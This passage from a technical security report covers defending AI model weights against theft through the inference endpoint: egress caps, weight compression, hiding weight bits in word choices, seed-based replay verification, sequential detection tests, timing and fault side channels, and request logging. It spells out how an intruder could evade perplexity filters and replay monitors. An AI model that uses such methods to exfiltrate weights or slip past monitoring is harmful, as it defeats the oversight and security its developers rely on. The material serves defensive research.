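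The encoding method, arithmetic coding, uses few bits for predictable tokens. A token to which the weaker model assigns probability q takes about −log₂(q) bits, so a token with a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits and one with a probability of 1% takes 6.6.

Researchers tested several versions in 2026. For conversations, they used LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, two large collections of real exchanges between people and chatbots. The Wikipedia figures in the table come from earlier work.

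| Method | Text | Size after compression |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, an ordinary compression program | Wikipedia | About 33% |
| Arithmetic coding with a language model | Wikipedia | About 10% |
| The same, with the model Mistral-7B | Real conversations | 18% |
| Mistral-7B with extra training for each topic | Real conversations | 9% |
| The strong model first shortens its own answer | Maths and coding answers | About 3% |

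To use the fourth method, the system must identify the topic. When it had to do so from the prompt alone, the size rose only slightly, to 10%. Unlike the first four methods, which reproduce the text exactly, the fifth changes the wording, so the company would have to check that the shorter answer was still right.

The researchers also tried sending almost no text. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem and then asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, so Opus's answers took up ten bits in total. This fixed 23–72% of the problems Haiku had got wrong alone on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones, which is too few for the method to replace ordinary responses.

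Compressing chat text to a tenth of its original size therefore seems achievable. The compressed text would still take more than one bit per token, over ten times the 0.1 bits in Greenblatt's example. This compression also takes extra compute, because both groups of machines must run the weaker model on every response. Other kinds of output may compress less well, especially images, audio and video, whose usual formats are already compressed.

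Some output can stay on the inner machines. Redwood Research suggests keeping the model's private reasoning there, along with any drafts the system generates and rejects. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on machines next to the servers, with their own cap on outgoing data.

In the example, compressing the text to a tenth of its size lets the company lower the cap to 100 gigabytes a day. The thief now needs ten days to take the 1-terabyte model.

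### Compressing the weights

A thief can also compress a model before sending it out. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the smaller version to work quickly and well as soon as they load it. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tested how much further a thief can compress a model as a result.

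The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and sorts similar groups into clusters. It replaces each group with the number of its cluster, then does the same with the remaining error up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the cluster numbers and trains the model briefly to recover its abilities.

The researchers measured the result with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The compression factors are relative to an original model with an assumed 16 bits per weight.

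| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, lost 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The larger model lost 22 points with milder compression. It received 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with one billion for the smaller model, so more training might have recovered some of the loss.

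The paper also suggests that attackers could reach 100-fold compression, but this is an extrapolation. The researchers compressed the much larger Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, and found that the rebuilt weights stayed close to the originals. They didn't fully evaluate that model, so the test doesn't show how well it would have worked. If larger models do compress better, frontier models would be easier to steal than the table implies.

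With 16-fold compression, the 1-terabyte model shrinks to 62.5 gigabytes. Under the cap of 100 gigabytes a day, the thief needs 15 hours.

| Text sent by the company | Weights sent by the thief | Cap per day | Shortest theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 day |
| Compressed to 10% | 1 TB | 100 GB | 10 days |
| Compressed to 10% | 62.5 GB (16-fold) | 100 GB | 15 hours |
| Compressed to 10% | 10 GB (100-fold, untested) | 100 GB | 2.4 hours |
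| Compressed to 3% | 62.5 GB (16-fold) | 30 GB | 50 hours |

The 15-hour estimate applies if the company stores its weights at 16 bits each. If it stores them at 8 bits, compressing them to 1.15 bits each shrinks the file only sevenfold, and the theft takes about 35 hours.

Brown and colleagues tried to make the weights harder to steal. Extra training designed to resist compression raised the thief's costs by only 3–10%. They also tested an older idea, in which the company regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. A thief can undo much of the rearrangement mathematically. The researchers recovered one layer with little computation, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

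Their most practical defence works only after a theft. They hid a 128-bit mark in one layer's weights to record when and where the company made that copy of the model. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after further training. If a stolen model turned up later, investigators could use the mark to identify which site had leaked it. They didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose.

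### A theft hidden in ordinary responses

The times above assume that the thief can fill the whole connection. Brown and colleagues model a more cautious thief, who has taken over the inference servers but faces a company that inspects everything leaving them. This thief opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the responses sent to those accounts. The number of days needed is

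T = M / (c × E × N × s)

and the chance of finishing undetected is

(1 − p)^T

The symbols are:

- M, the size of the weights in bits
- c, the factor by which the thief compresses them (the paper writes this as a fraction and multiplies by it)
- E, the number of bits the service sends to each account per day
- N, the number of accounts the thief uses each day
- s, the share of the output that can carry hidden data
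- p, the chance that the company detects the theft on any one day

The researchers chose values for a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, about the size they assumed for GPT-4. They assumed that the thief had 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of the service's daily users, and that a tenth of the output could carry hidden data. They set c at 32, above the 28-fold compression that lowered the smaller Qwen2 model's score by eight points. With these values, the formula gives the following times.

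| Daily output per account | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output matters even more than compression. A company could therefore generate images, audio and video on separate machines, so that only text leaves the servers holding the language model. The estimated times for these outputs are the least certain, because the researchers took the one-tenth share from work on text and applied it to all other types of output.

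The thief's chance of success depends strongly on p, the chance that the company notices the theft on a given day, which the researchers assumed was 0.1%. At that rate, the thief has an 83% chance of going unnoticed for the 188 days needed for text alone. If p were 1%, that chance would fall to 15%. The formula keeps p the same however much the thief sends, but a real thief who used more accounts would probably be easier to catch.

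In the 1-terabyte example, a thief who controls 0.2% of the users and a tenth of their output could hide only 200 megabytes a day, so moving 62.5 gigabytes would take about 312 days. The cap has little effect on this thief, who never needs to exceed normal traffic.

### Would anyone miss a day's traffic?

One objection to the one-day figure is that the thief would have to displace every customer's response, and staff would surely notice if all requests failed for 24 hours. On this view, the practical limits on a thief are the spare capacity under the cap and how long an obvious attack can continue before someone stops it.

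The paper on the text-compression tests also supports a cap, but for a narrower purpose. Without a cap, the thief can finish before anyone responds, even if the theft is obvious. A cap forces the thief to choose between a fast theft that people will notice and a slow one that gives monitoring more chances to catch it.

Spare capacity can be large because customers don't send requests evenly through the day. Suppose the compressed responses average 100 gigabytes a day but go out at three times that rate during busy hours. A simple rate cap then has to allow 300 gigabytes a day. The thief could use the spare capacity, which averages 200 gigabytes a day, without delaying any customer, and would finish in seven and a half hours.

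A second cap, on the daily total, would remove most of this room. If the company allows the same short peaks but no more than 110 gigabytes in any 24 hours, the thief has about 10 gigabytes a day to spare and needs more than six days. The company would have to raise the daily cap as its business grew, and an unexpectedly busy day could leave customers waiting.

### What Anthropic has put in place

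Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025 as one of more than 100 security measures. The controls limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold the company's model weights, and security systems can block traffic when its volume looks suspicious. The accompanying report described the controls as experimental, while most of the other measures were established practices. Anthropic hoped to eventually lower the limits so far that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

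To set limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and how. It says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Even a cap too loose to stop a theft can therefore be useful, because staff have to account for every large flow before setting it. Their records can then serve as the baseline for alarms.

Anthropic paired the cap with two-party control over the weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This makes a single stolen account less useful and leaves the security team fewer legitimate reads of the weights to examine, each with a stated reason.

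In February 2026, Anthropic listed the egress limits first among ten notable controls on weight security. It said they made large thefts slower and easier to detect, but didn't claim that they prevented them. Some of the other nine close routes around the cap:

- Cloud settings stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area.
- Systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials.
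- Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

Neither the 2025 report nor the February list gives the actual limit in bytes per day, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

The August 2026 report still lists the egress limits. According to ai.rud.is, the published version withholds caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so the egress limits may be among them. According to the report, securing the weights is likely to become harder, because Anthropic is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and because its defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Attacks by states remain out of scope, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers unacceptable for models this capable.

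### Limits built into the hardware

A cap set in software fails if an intruder can change the setting. The draft SL5 standard therefore requires hardware to enforce the limit on data leaving its Weight Enclaves. The company sets the limit based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

The standard makes this conditional on the protected model being substantially larger than the output that needs to leave. If it isn't, the company has to use other controls. The 1-terabyte example would fail that test over any useful period, because its daily output is as large as the model. An SL5 network has no public endpoint and so no customer traffic, but a company whose own staff and agents use the model heavily could still produce a lot of text.

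Redwood Research suggests ways to build such a boundary. The outgoing cable could be physically incapable of high speeds. Optical splitters could copy its traffic to several independent counters built from different hardware, so that an intruder would have to compromise all of them to hide a transfer. Each counter could be a simple device with its own display and no internet connection. Most traffic flows inward, so some cables might carry data only in that direction.

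These are design proposals. The standard's publication doesn't show that anyone has operated a frontier model behind such a limit.

### Where a cap is hard to apply

Some legitimate transfers are as large as the theft of a model would be, because a company has to copy each new model from the training cluster to the machines that will serve it. Under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, one copy of a 1-terabyte model would take ten days. The SL5 standard requires companies to move anything above the limit on encrypted physical media. A company that uses the network instead needs an exception to the cap, which a thief could try to exploit. The company should fix the destination, size and time of the transfer in advance, require two people to approve them, and close the route afterward.

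Training across several sites is harder still, because each exchange of gradients can be as large as the model itself. The draft standard acknowledges that its limits might rule out such training and asks for ideas.

A company that serves one model from several sites also has to add up the traffic leaving all of them. Suppose ten sites each have a cap of 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would need more than six days to take the compressed weights from one site, but could finish in 15 hours by taking a different tenth from each, and the traffic at every site may still look normal. In February, Anthropic was offering its main models through three cloud services as well as its own, so adding up the traffic may mean combining records from several companies.

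Exceptions tend to accumulate even without an attack. An engineer who needs to export a large dataset may get a temporary exception that nobody removes. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its remaining tasks. A company should give each exception an owner and an expiry date, and should count the excepted traffic in the total.

Data can also leave through many small channels, such as name lookups, error logs, software updates and administrators' sessions. A thief who spread 62.5 gigabytes over 20 such channels for 30 days would send only about 100 megabytes a day through each. The counter should therefore sit at the physical boundary, where it can measure traffic over every protocol. Shared servers inside that boundary need monitoring too, as OpenAI's package server showed.

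A cap on outgoing data may not protect small models at all. A company that adapts an open model may need to protect only the adaptation, which can be 10 to 200 megabytes. An informal survey of about 20 people working on AI safety suggested that their use of AI tools sends out about 0.7 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief could take the adaptation file in 20 minutes to seven hours. For files this small, access controls and alarms on reads matter more than a cap.

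A cap also does not stop an intruder who leaves the weights in place. Redwood Research notes that an intruder could run the model on the company's own machines and send out only the answers. An intruder could also train a smaller copy there and steal that, though the training would occupy many accelerators for some time.

### Alarms to put beside the cap

A cap gives the defender a fixed amount of time, which only helps if an alarm goes off early enough. The alarms below are design suggestions to address the weaknesses above, and nobody has published tests of them against a real theft of weights.

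- **Unexplained bytes.** The gateway knows which responses it delivered, so the company can calculate how much data they should have taken up. If the boundary counter recorded 105 gigabytes and the responses account for 100, something else sent the remaining 5. This check misses data hidden inside the responses, which the company can look for by recomputing them.
- **Slow accumulation.** At 5 gigabytes a day, a thief would take the compressed weights in less than two weeks without producing an unusual hour. Totals for each destination should therefore cover weeks as well as minutes.
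- **Long periods near the cap.** Heavy demand can cause this, but requests at the gateway should rise at the same time. If customers' responses slow down while the number of requests stays flat, another program may be using the connection.
- **Changes to the cap.** Any new exemption, higher limit or silent counter should alert someone who didn't make the change. So should two counters that disagree.
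- **Preparation for a theft.** Compressing the weights takes computation and temporary storage. Brown and colleagues note that a thief could work on small pieces to keep both low, so this alarm is less reliable than one on unapproved reads of the weights.

The company can also have an alarm lower the cap automatically. If an alarm cut the example's limit from 100 gigabytes a day to 10, a thief who had just started would need more than six days instead of 15 hours. Most customers would also have to wait while staff investigated, so the company would need to trust the alarm before letting it trigger the cut without human approval. A milder version could block only the unexplained traffic and let responses through.

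## Replaying model responses to find hidden data

A cap on outgoing data slows a theft, but it can't reveal one hidden in ordinary responses. An intruder who controls the inference server can choose which words it sends. Where two words would fit equally well, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1, so a response with 50 such choices can carry 50 bits of the model's weights. An accomplice with a customer account then reads the bits back from the text, while the gateway's log would contain only a sensible answer to a customer's question. Security researchers call this way of hiding data steganography.

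### Why filters miss hidden data

A pattern filter looks for signs such as long strings of random characters. It can catch a thief who pastes encoded weights into a response, but not one who hides them in the choice of words.

In 2024, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposed a broader test. A small language model reads all outgoing text, and the company flags anything the model finds improbable. The measure is perplexity:

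perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln qᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and qᵢ is the probability that the small model gave to token i. If it gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Weights written out directly as tokens would have a far higher perplexity than normal prose. A company could even let 100 megabytes of flagged text through each day, because 2 terabytes of weights would take 20,000 days to send at that rate.

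Critics replied that an attacker can encode any data in the choices of wording that natural language allows, and the text will still look natural. The proposer answered that the filter would at least force the attacker to spread the data over more text, but had no measurements of how much more.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) later showed in *DiFR* that detectors relying on this kind of average are easy to fool. They tested detectors that use cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, by running a degraded copy of the model Llama 3.1 8B and adjusting its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until its average cross-entropy matched the original's. The detectors then did little better than guessing. The experiment involved altered models, not hidden data, but someone hiding data could also aim for a normal average.

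The defender has to remove the randomness from the model's responses, because a better filter wouldn't solve the problem. Cryptographers proved in 2002, under standard assumptions, that if honest text contains enough randomness, someone can in principle hide messages in it so that any practical filter flags the altered text hardly more often than it flags honest text.

### Making the random choice repeatable

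A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Most services add some randomness to these scores so that responses vary. In a common method, Gumbel-max sampling, the server adds a random number to each score and sends the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the random number and T is the temperature. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a sampling seed, and anyone who has the seed can produce the same numbers again.

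Suppose the next word could be "big", "large" or "huge", and the temperature is 1. The table shows the totals for two different seeds.

| Token | Model's score | Seed A adds | Total | Seed B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 | −0.20 | 1.80 |
| large | 1.50 | 1.10 | 2.60 | 0.29 | 1.79 |
| huge | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

With seed A, an honest server sends "large", which wins by 0.30. If a server sends "big" instead, someone should find out why. With seed B, "big" wins by only 0.01, and a tiny error in the scores would make "large" the winner. A checker has to accept either word in that case, so an attacker could hide one bit in the choice without being detected.

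### Why honest machines disagree

Such tiny errors are common because computers round their results. For example, a machine that keeps four digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds that to 1,001.

GPUs add long lists of numbers to calculate each score, and the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. Servers process requests from several customers in one batch. *BlockLock* (2026) explains that the order depends on the lengths of the other requests in the batch, so other customers' requests can slightly change a customer's scores. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that batching is the main reason models give varying answers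 even without sampling randomness. Using a different GPU type or software version adds further differences. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small difference can also send a token to another part of the model.

Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens still match when a second machine repeats the calculation with the same seed. Where tokens differ, there are usually only two or three plausible candidates. Busy commercial services may be less consistent. When researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the responses branched at about 5% of the points where they could have. On the researchers' own server, Llama 3.1 8B branched at 0.2% of these points.

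A company can remove these differences by making the GPUs add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, but this slows them down. In one *LLM-42* (2026) test, throughput fell by 56% when one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. A later version in SGLang, a free program for serving models, reduced the overhead to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* instead keep the shape of each batch fixed so the server can use mostly standard routines.

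If calculations were fully repeatable, a single mismatch would be strong evidence of a fault or tampering. But the verifier would need matching hardware and software. Most work on replay therefore allows for some innocent mismatches and focuses on distinguishing them from deliberate ones.

### The replay procedure

Researchers proposed the following procedure in 2025.

1. A trusted machine gives each request a sampling seed.
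2. A log outside the inference server's control records the prompt, response, seed, sampling settings and exact model version.
3. The company secretly picks a random sample of the logged responses.
4. An isolated verification server loads a trusted copy of the model and reads each prompt and response in a single pass.
5. At each position, it uses the seed to work out which token should have come next and compares that with the token in the log.
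6. It reports large or repeated differences to the security team.

Checking a response typically has three to five times the throughput of generating it, because the inference server has to write one token at a time, while the verification server already has the whole response and can calculate every position in parallel. The verification server also predicts each token from the text that the customer received, so one benign mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

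The procedure relies on several things that an intruder might attack:

- **The log.** An unlogged response escapes the check, so every response leaving the server must have a matching request and log entry.
- **The sample.** An intruder who can predict which responses the company will check can hide data in the others.
- **The seed.** An intruder who can choose seeds can keep trying until an honest calculation produces the desired words. The company also has to limit retries for this reason.
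- **The verification server.** It has to run its code correctly, and it holds another copy of the weights. It needs to send out only its verdicts, so the company can restrict its outgoing data very tightly.

### How much an attacker could still send

The researchers analysed the procedure as a security game. An attacker on the inference server receives a random secret, which stands for part of the weights, and writes a response. A warden who knows the seed either blocks the response or lets it through. The attacker wins if the response gets through and an accomplice recovers the whole secret.

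If the warden would accept |Aₜ| different tokens at position t, a response can carry at most

Σ log₂|Aₜ| bits

Suppose a response has 500 tokens, and the warden accepts either of two tokens at ten positions and only one token at each of the others. Only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the response would pass, so it can carry 10 bits. An attacker who tried to send a 30-bit secret this way would have about a one in a million chance of succeeding. Without the check, each token from a 150,000-token vocabulary could carry about 17 bits, so the response could carry about 8,600 bits.

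This limit doesn't depend on how the attacker encodes the data. It applies even if the accomplice knows the seed and can calculate the model's exact probabilities, so most real attackers would do worse.

To measure the limit, the researchers generated responses of up to 500 tokens to 500 real chatbot prompts, using four models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They sorted tokens into three classes. A "safe" token was plausible given the seed and normal rounding. A "suspicious" token was implausible but still among the model's top-ranked candidates, and a "dangerous" token was implausible and ranked lower.

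For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the output's theoretical capacity, which would make theft at least 200 times slower. The rule wrongly classed fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the results slightly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) converts the 0.5% into about 0.1 bits per token.

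The 200-fold slowdown is measured against an attacker who can send any token, which would produce gibberish. An attacker who keeps the text readable can hide far fewer than 17 bits per token, so replay would slow them by a smaller factor.

The slowdown also depends on the prompts. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) measured a 146-fold slowdown for the same model with ordinary prompts, but only a 60- to 118-fold slowdown across six models when the attacker also chose the prompts. Kezins recommends adjusting each token's tolerance according to the model's uncertainty at that token.

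### Detecting an altered model

Replay can also show that a server is running the wrong model or settings, through sabotage or by mistake. Karvonen and colleagues score each token by how far its total falls below the winner's. In the example with seed A, sending "big" instead of "large" would score 0.30, while a matching token always scores zero. They average the scores over many tokens, because even an altered model often produces the same token as the original.

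They tested three models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. The number of tokens needed depended on the size of the change:

- They could almost perfectly identify a model with weights compressed to 4 bits after 300 tokens.
- A wrong sampling seed took 100–500 tokens.
- Storing the model's working memory of the text at 8 bits typically took 1,000–5,000.

When the two machines had different GPUs, the method struggled with the smallest changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Matching the hardware and software solved this.

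The researchers also compared compressed records of the model's internal calculations and detected the 4-bit model after two tokens. But these records don't show whether the model generated the text, because an intruder could write any text, run it through the correct model and produce a matching record. A company looking for hidden data therefore needs the seed check as well.

Companies also have reason to use replay to catch ordinary bugs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a fault in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Their method needs access to the weights, so customers can't use it to check a closed model. They also didn't test it with speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up responses by having a smaller model draft tokens for the larger one.

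### Adding up evidence across responses

Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would produce many false flags at a large service. A service that sends 1 terabyte of text a day, at four bytes per token, sends 250 billion tokens. Checking 1% of them would produce 250,000 false flags a day. The paper that proposed replay leaves it to each company to decide how to combine the flags.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first "dangerous" token, on sequences of 250 responses from four models. It raised a false alarm in at least 98% of the honest sequences, because honest sampling sometimes picks a lower-ranked token, where a rounding difference can trigger the alarm. It missed every sequence from an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker chose only among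 the model's top candidates, which the rule never classes as dangerous.

Their own test records whether each response contains a mismatch where the winning token's lead exceeds each of seven margins, starting from zero. Counting responses with any mismatch wouldn't help much, because 41–87% of honest responses had at least one. But honest mismatches are rare where the winning token leads by a wide margin. Their rate fell from 10–40% of tokens at the narrowest margins to below 0.1% at the widest.

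The company first measures how often this happens in trusted traffic and sets a cautious upper limit, q, for each margin. The evidence for each margin starts at 1. After every response, the test multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the response contained such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The test sets λ using only earlier responses, and sets it to zero unless mismatches have been more frequent than q.

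Suppose q is 20% and λ is 2.5. A response with a mismatch triples the evidence, and one without halves it. If honest responses have a mismatch 20% of the time, the average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. If an attack raises the rate to 60%, 20 responses would typically include 12 with a mismatch and 8 without. The evidence would reach 3¹² / 2⁸, or about 2,076.

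The test averages the evidence for the seven margins and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that the company set a limit too low. The total chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%.

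The table shows the results. For attackers who know the seed, it gives the highest leak rate tested on each model.

| Model | Honest responses with a mismatch | Median responses to alarm, seed unknown | Highest leak rate tested, seed known (bits per token) | Sequences detected, seed known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2% | 6 | 0.0357 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87.2% | 10 | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
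| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 9 | 0.0474 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.8% | 14 | 0.0304 | 0% |

The test caught every sequence from attackers who didn't know the seed and raised no false alarms. Those attackers also leaked data faster, at 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, which made them easier to catch. An attacker who knows the seed can limit changes to tokens where the margin is narrow, which is where rounding changes tokens in honest responses. The test did worst on the two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, because their honest responses had more mismatches at wide margins. Four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause.

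These results give companies a reason to keep the seed off the inference server. A separate machine could hold it and choose each token from the scores that the inference server sends. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a similar exchange, covering about 50 candidates, would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. The accomplices in these tests needed token probabilities to decode the data, so companies can also stop returning those probabilities to customers. That wouldn't stop an attacker who used a slower code that can be decoded from the text alone.

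The test may do better or worse in a real service. The researchers ran one request at a time, which avoided the rounding differences that batching causes. But they used only 125 responses to set the limits. By their formula, a kind of mismatch that never appears in those 125 still gets a limit of about 5.6%. With 12,500 responses, the limit would be about 0.06%, which would leave an attacker less room to hide data.

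The 1% guarantee holds only if the traffic still resembles the traffic used to set the limits. A different mix of prompts, a new model version or different GPUs could require new measurements. The first measurements also need to be free of an intruder's activity.

### What a slow leak could take

An attacker who leaked 0.0304 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B went undetected across all 250 responses. Checking more responses might not expose the attacker, because evidence can't accumulate while mismatches stay below the company's limits.

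At that rate, a service that sends 250 billion tokens a day could leak 7.6 billion bits a day, or just under 1 gigabyte. Leaking a 1-terabyte model would take about 1,050 days. The 16-fold compression described earlier would cut the time to about 66 days. If each token took up two bytes instead of four, the same terabyte of daily traffic would contain twice as many tokens, and both times would halve.

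These times also apply only if the accomplices receive every response the service sends. If their accounts received only 0.2% of the traffic, as in the earlier example of a hidden theft, even the compressed model would take about 90 years to steal.

A much larger service could leak a model far sooner. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 1 terabyte in under three days at 0.1 bits per token. Their cluster produces about 140 times as many tokens as the service above, and they assume the attacker controls all of its output. Replay limits how much data can be hidden in each token, so how long a theft takes still depends on how many tokens the accomplices can collect.

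Replay does little to protect small secrets. At 0.0304 bits per token, an attacker could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 responses of 500 tokens. A company should keep such keys off its inference servers wherever possible.

### How many responses to check

A company that checks a random 1% of responses has a 95% chance of checking at least one of 300 tampered responses, by the same formula as for sampled transcripts. For the 17 responses that carry the encryption key, the chance is 16%. Stealing the weights would require so many responses that the company would almost certainly check some of them.

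The sequential test needed a median of 6 to 14 tampered responses to detect even the easier attackers, so checking a single one may not reveal the attack. If every response carried hidden data and the company checked 1% of them, about 600 to 1,400 responses would go out before the test raised an alarm. At the leak rates tested, those responses would contain at most around 10 kilobytes of stolen data.

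An attacker who tampers with only a few responses is harder to catch. Suppose 15% of honest responses contain a certain kind of mismatch, 60% of tampered ones do, and the company's limit is 20%. If the attacker tampers with one response in 100, the overall rate rises only to 15.45%, which is still under the limit, so the test provides no evidence of tampering. The company could run separate tests for each server or customer account, where tampered responses might make up a larger share. But each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so 1,000 tests could produce up to ten false alarms on average.

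The extra computing is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Checking 1% of responses should add less than 1%, because checking is faster than generating. The researchers who proposed replay estimate that one verification GPU for about 200,000 inference GPUs would be enough to detect a large theft, assuming the attacker tampers with a substantial share of responses, such as 1%. The company also has to build the log, keep old model versions available and make the verification server reproduce every sampling setting.

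### Protecting the logs

Replay needs the full prompt and response, so it adds to the private data the company has to protect. Some customers may also have contracts that forbid keeping their data.

A company could reduce the risk by having a trusted gateway make the random selection after each response is sent, then keeping only the selected 1% and deleting it after the check, but investigators couldn't go back to the other 99% after an alarm. Staff can also start with scores instead of text. One proposal is to count suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms and look more closely only when a count passes a set limit.

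Checks between organisations need stronger privacy protection, because one side may not want the other to see its data at all. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes recording cryptographic commitments to encrypted traffic. These commitments hide the contents but prevent anyone from changing them later. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the operator has to show that an approved computation would probably have produced them.

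### Channels that replay doesn't cover

Replay checks which words the server sent, but an intruder can also hide data in their timing. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway device that holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Even then, the number of packets in each 10-millisecond window could carry up to 19 bits on a 100-gigabit link, or about 20 megabytes a day. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more. The device would also fix the number and order of packets, leaving the opening and closing of connections as the main way to send hidden data.

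An intruder could also leak data by faking hardware failures. If a response can stop at any of 8,000 points, the stopping point can carry about 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, so an intruder who faked that many could send roughly 1,000 bits a day without raising the failure rate above what the company might consider normal. That is far too slow to steal model weights, but it could leak an encryption key in about six hours. The device is still a design, and nobody has tested it in a working data centre.

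Replay also can't detect hidden data if the approved model produces it. Someone might train a model to take secrets from its prompts and hide them in its responses, and a verification server running the same model would then produce the same words. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) studies this case with five open models trained to hide 32-bit secrets in natural-looking text. It looks for the secrets in the models' internal calculations, where they can become easier to read as a model prepares to output them. If an intruder had replaced the approved model with one trained to hide secrets, replay could reveal the swap, as long as the verification server still had a clean copy of the approved model.

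## Finding abuse in the endpoint's request logs

Replay can confirm that the approved model generated a response, but not that the customer was entitled to it, and even a valid, paid-for request can be part of an attack.

A single exchange may not reveal abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that promised human company. In two weeks, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model read like ordinary role play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how it made money.

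The defender therefore has to look at what an account does over days or weeks. Since one customer can open thousands of accounts, the defender also has to look at groups of accounts.

### What to log

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Account, organisation and an identifier for the key | Collecting one customer's requests |
| Times when the request arrived and the response ended | Measuring rates, and finding accounts that one program controls |
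| Model requested, and whether the service refused | Noticing someone who tests what a key can open |
| Tokens in and out, and cost | Noticing a jump in use |
| Network address and client software | Comparing a request with the key's usual origin |
| Payment method, sign-up details and account age | Linking accounts that claim to be unrelated |
| Fingerprint of the prompt's fixed opening | Finding one template in many accounts |
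| Options, such as token probabilities | Noticing attempts to measure the model itself |
| Result of each safety check | Counting repeated attempts |
| Route: direct, cloud platform or reseller | Knowing whose customer sent the request |

The log should store an identifier for the key, never the key itself, because anyone who stole the log could use the keys in it. It also has to include refused requests, which some services don't keep.

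An ordinary hash makes a poor template fingerprint because changing one word changes the whole hash. A better method compares the short word sequences in two prompts:

similarity = sequences in both prompts / distinct sequences in either

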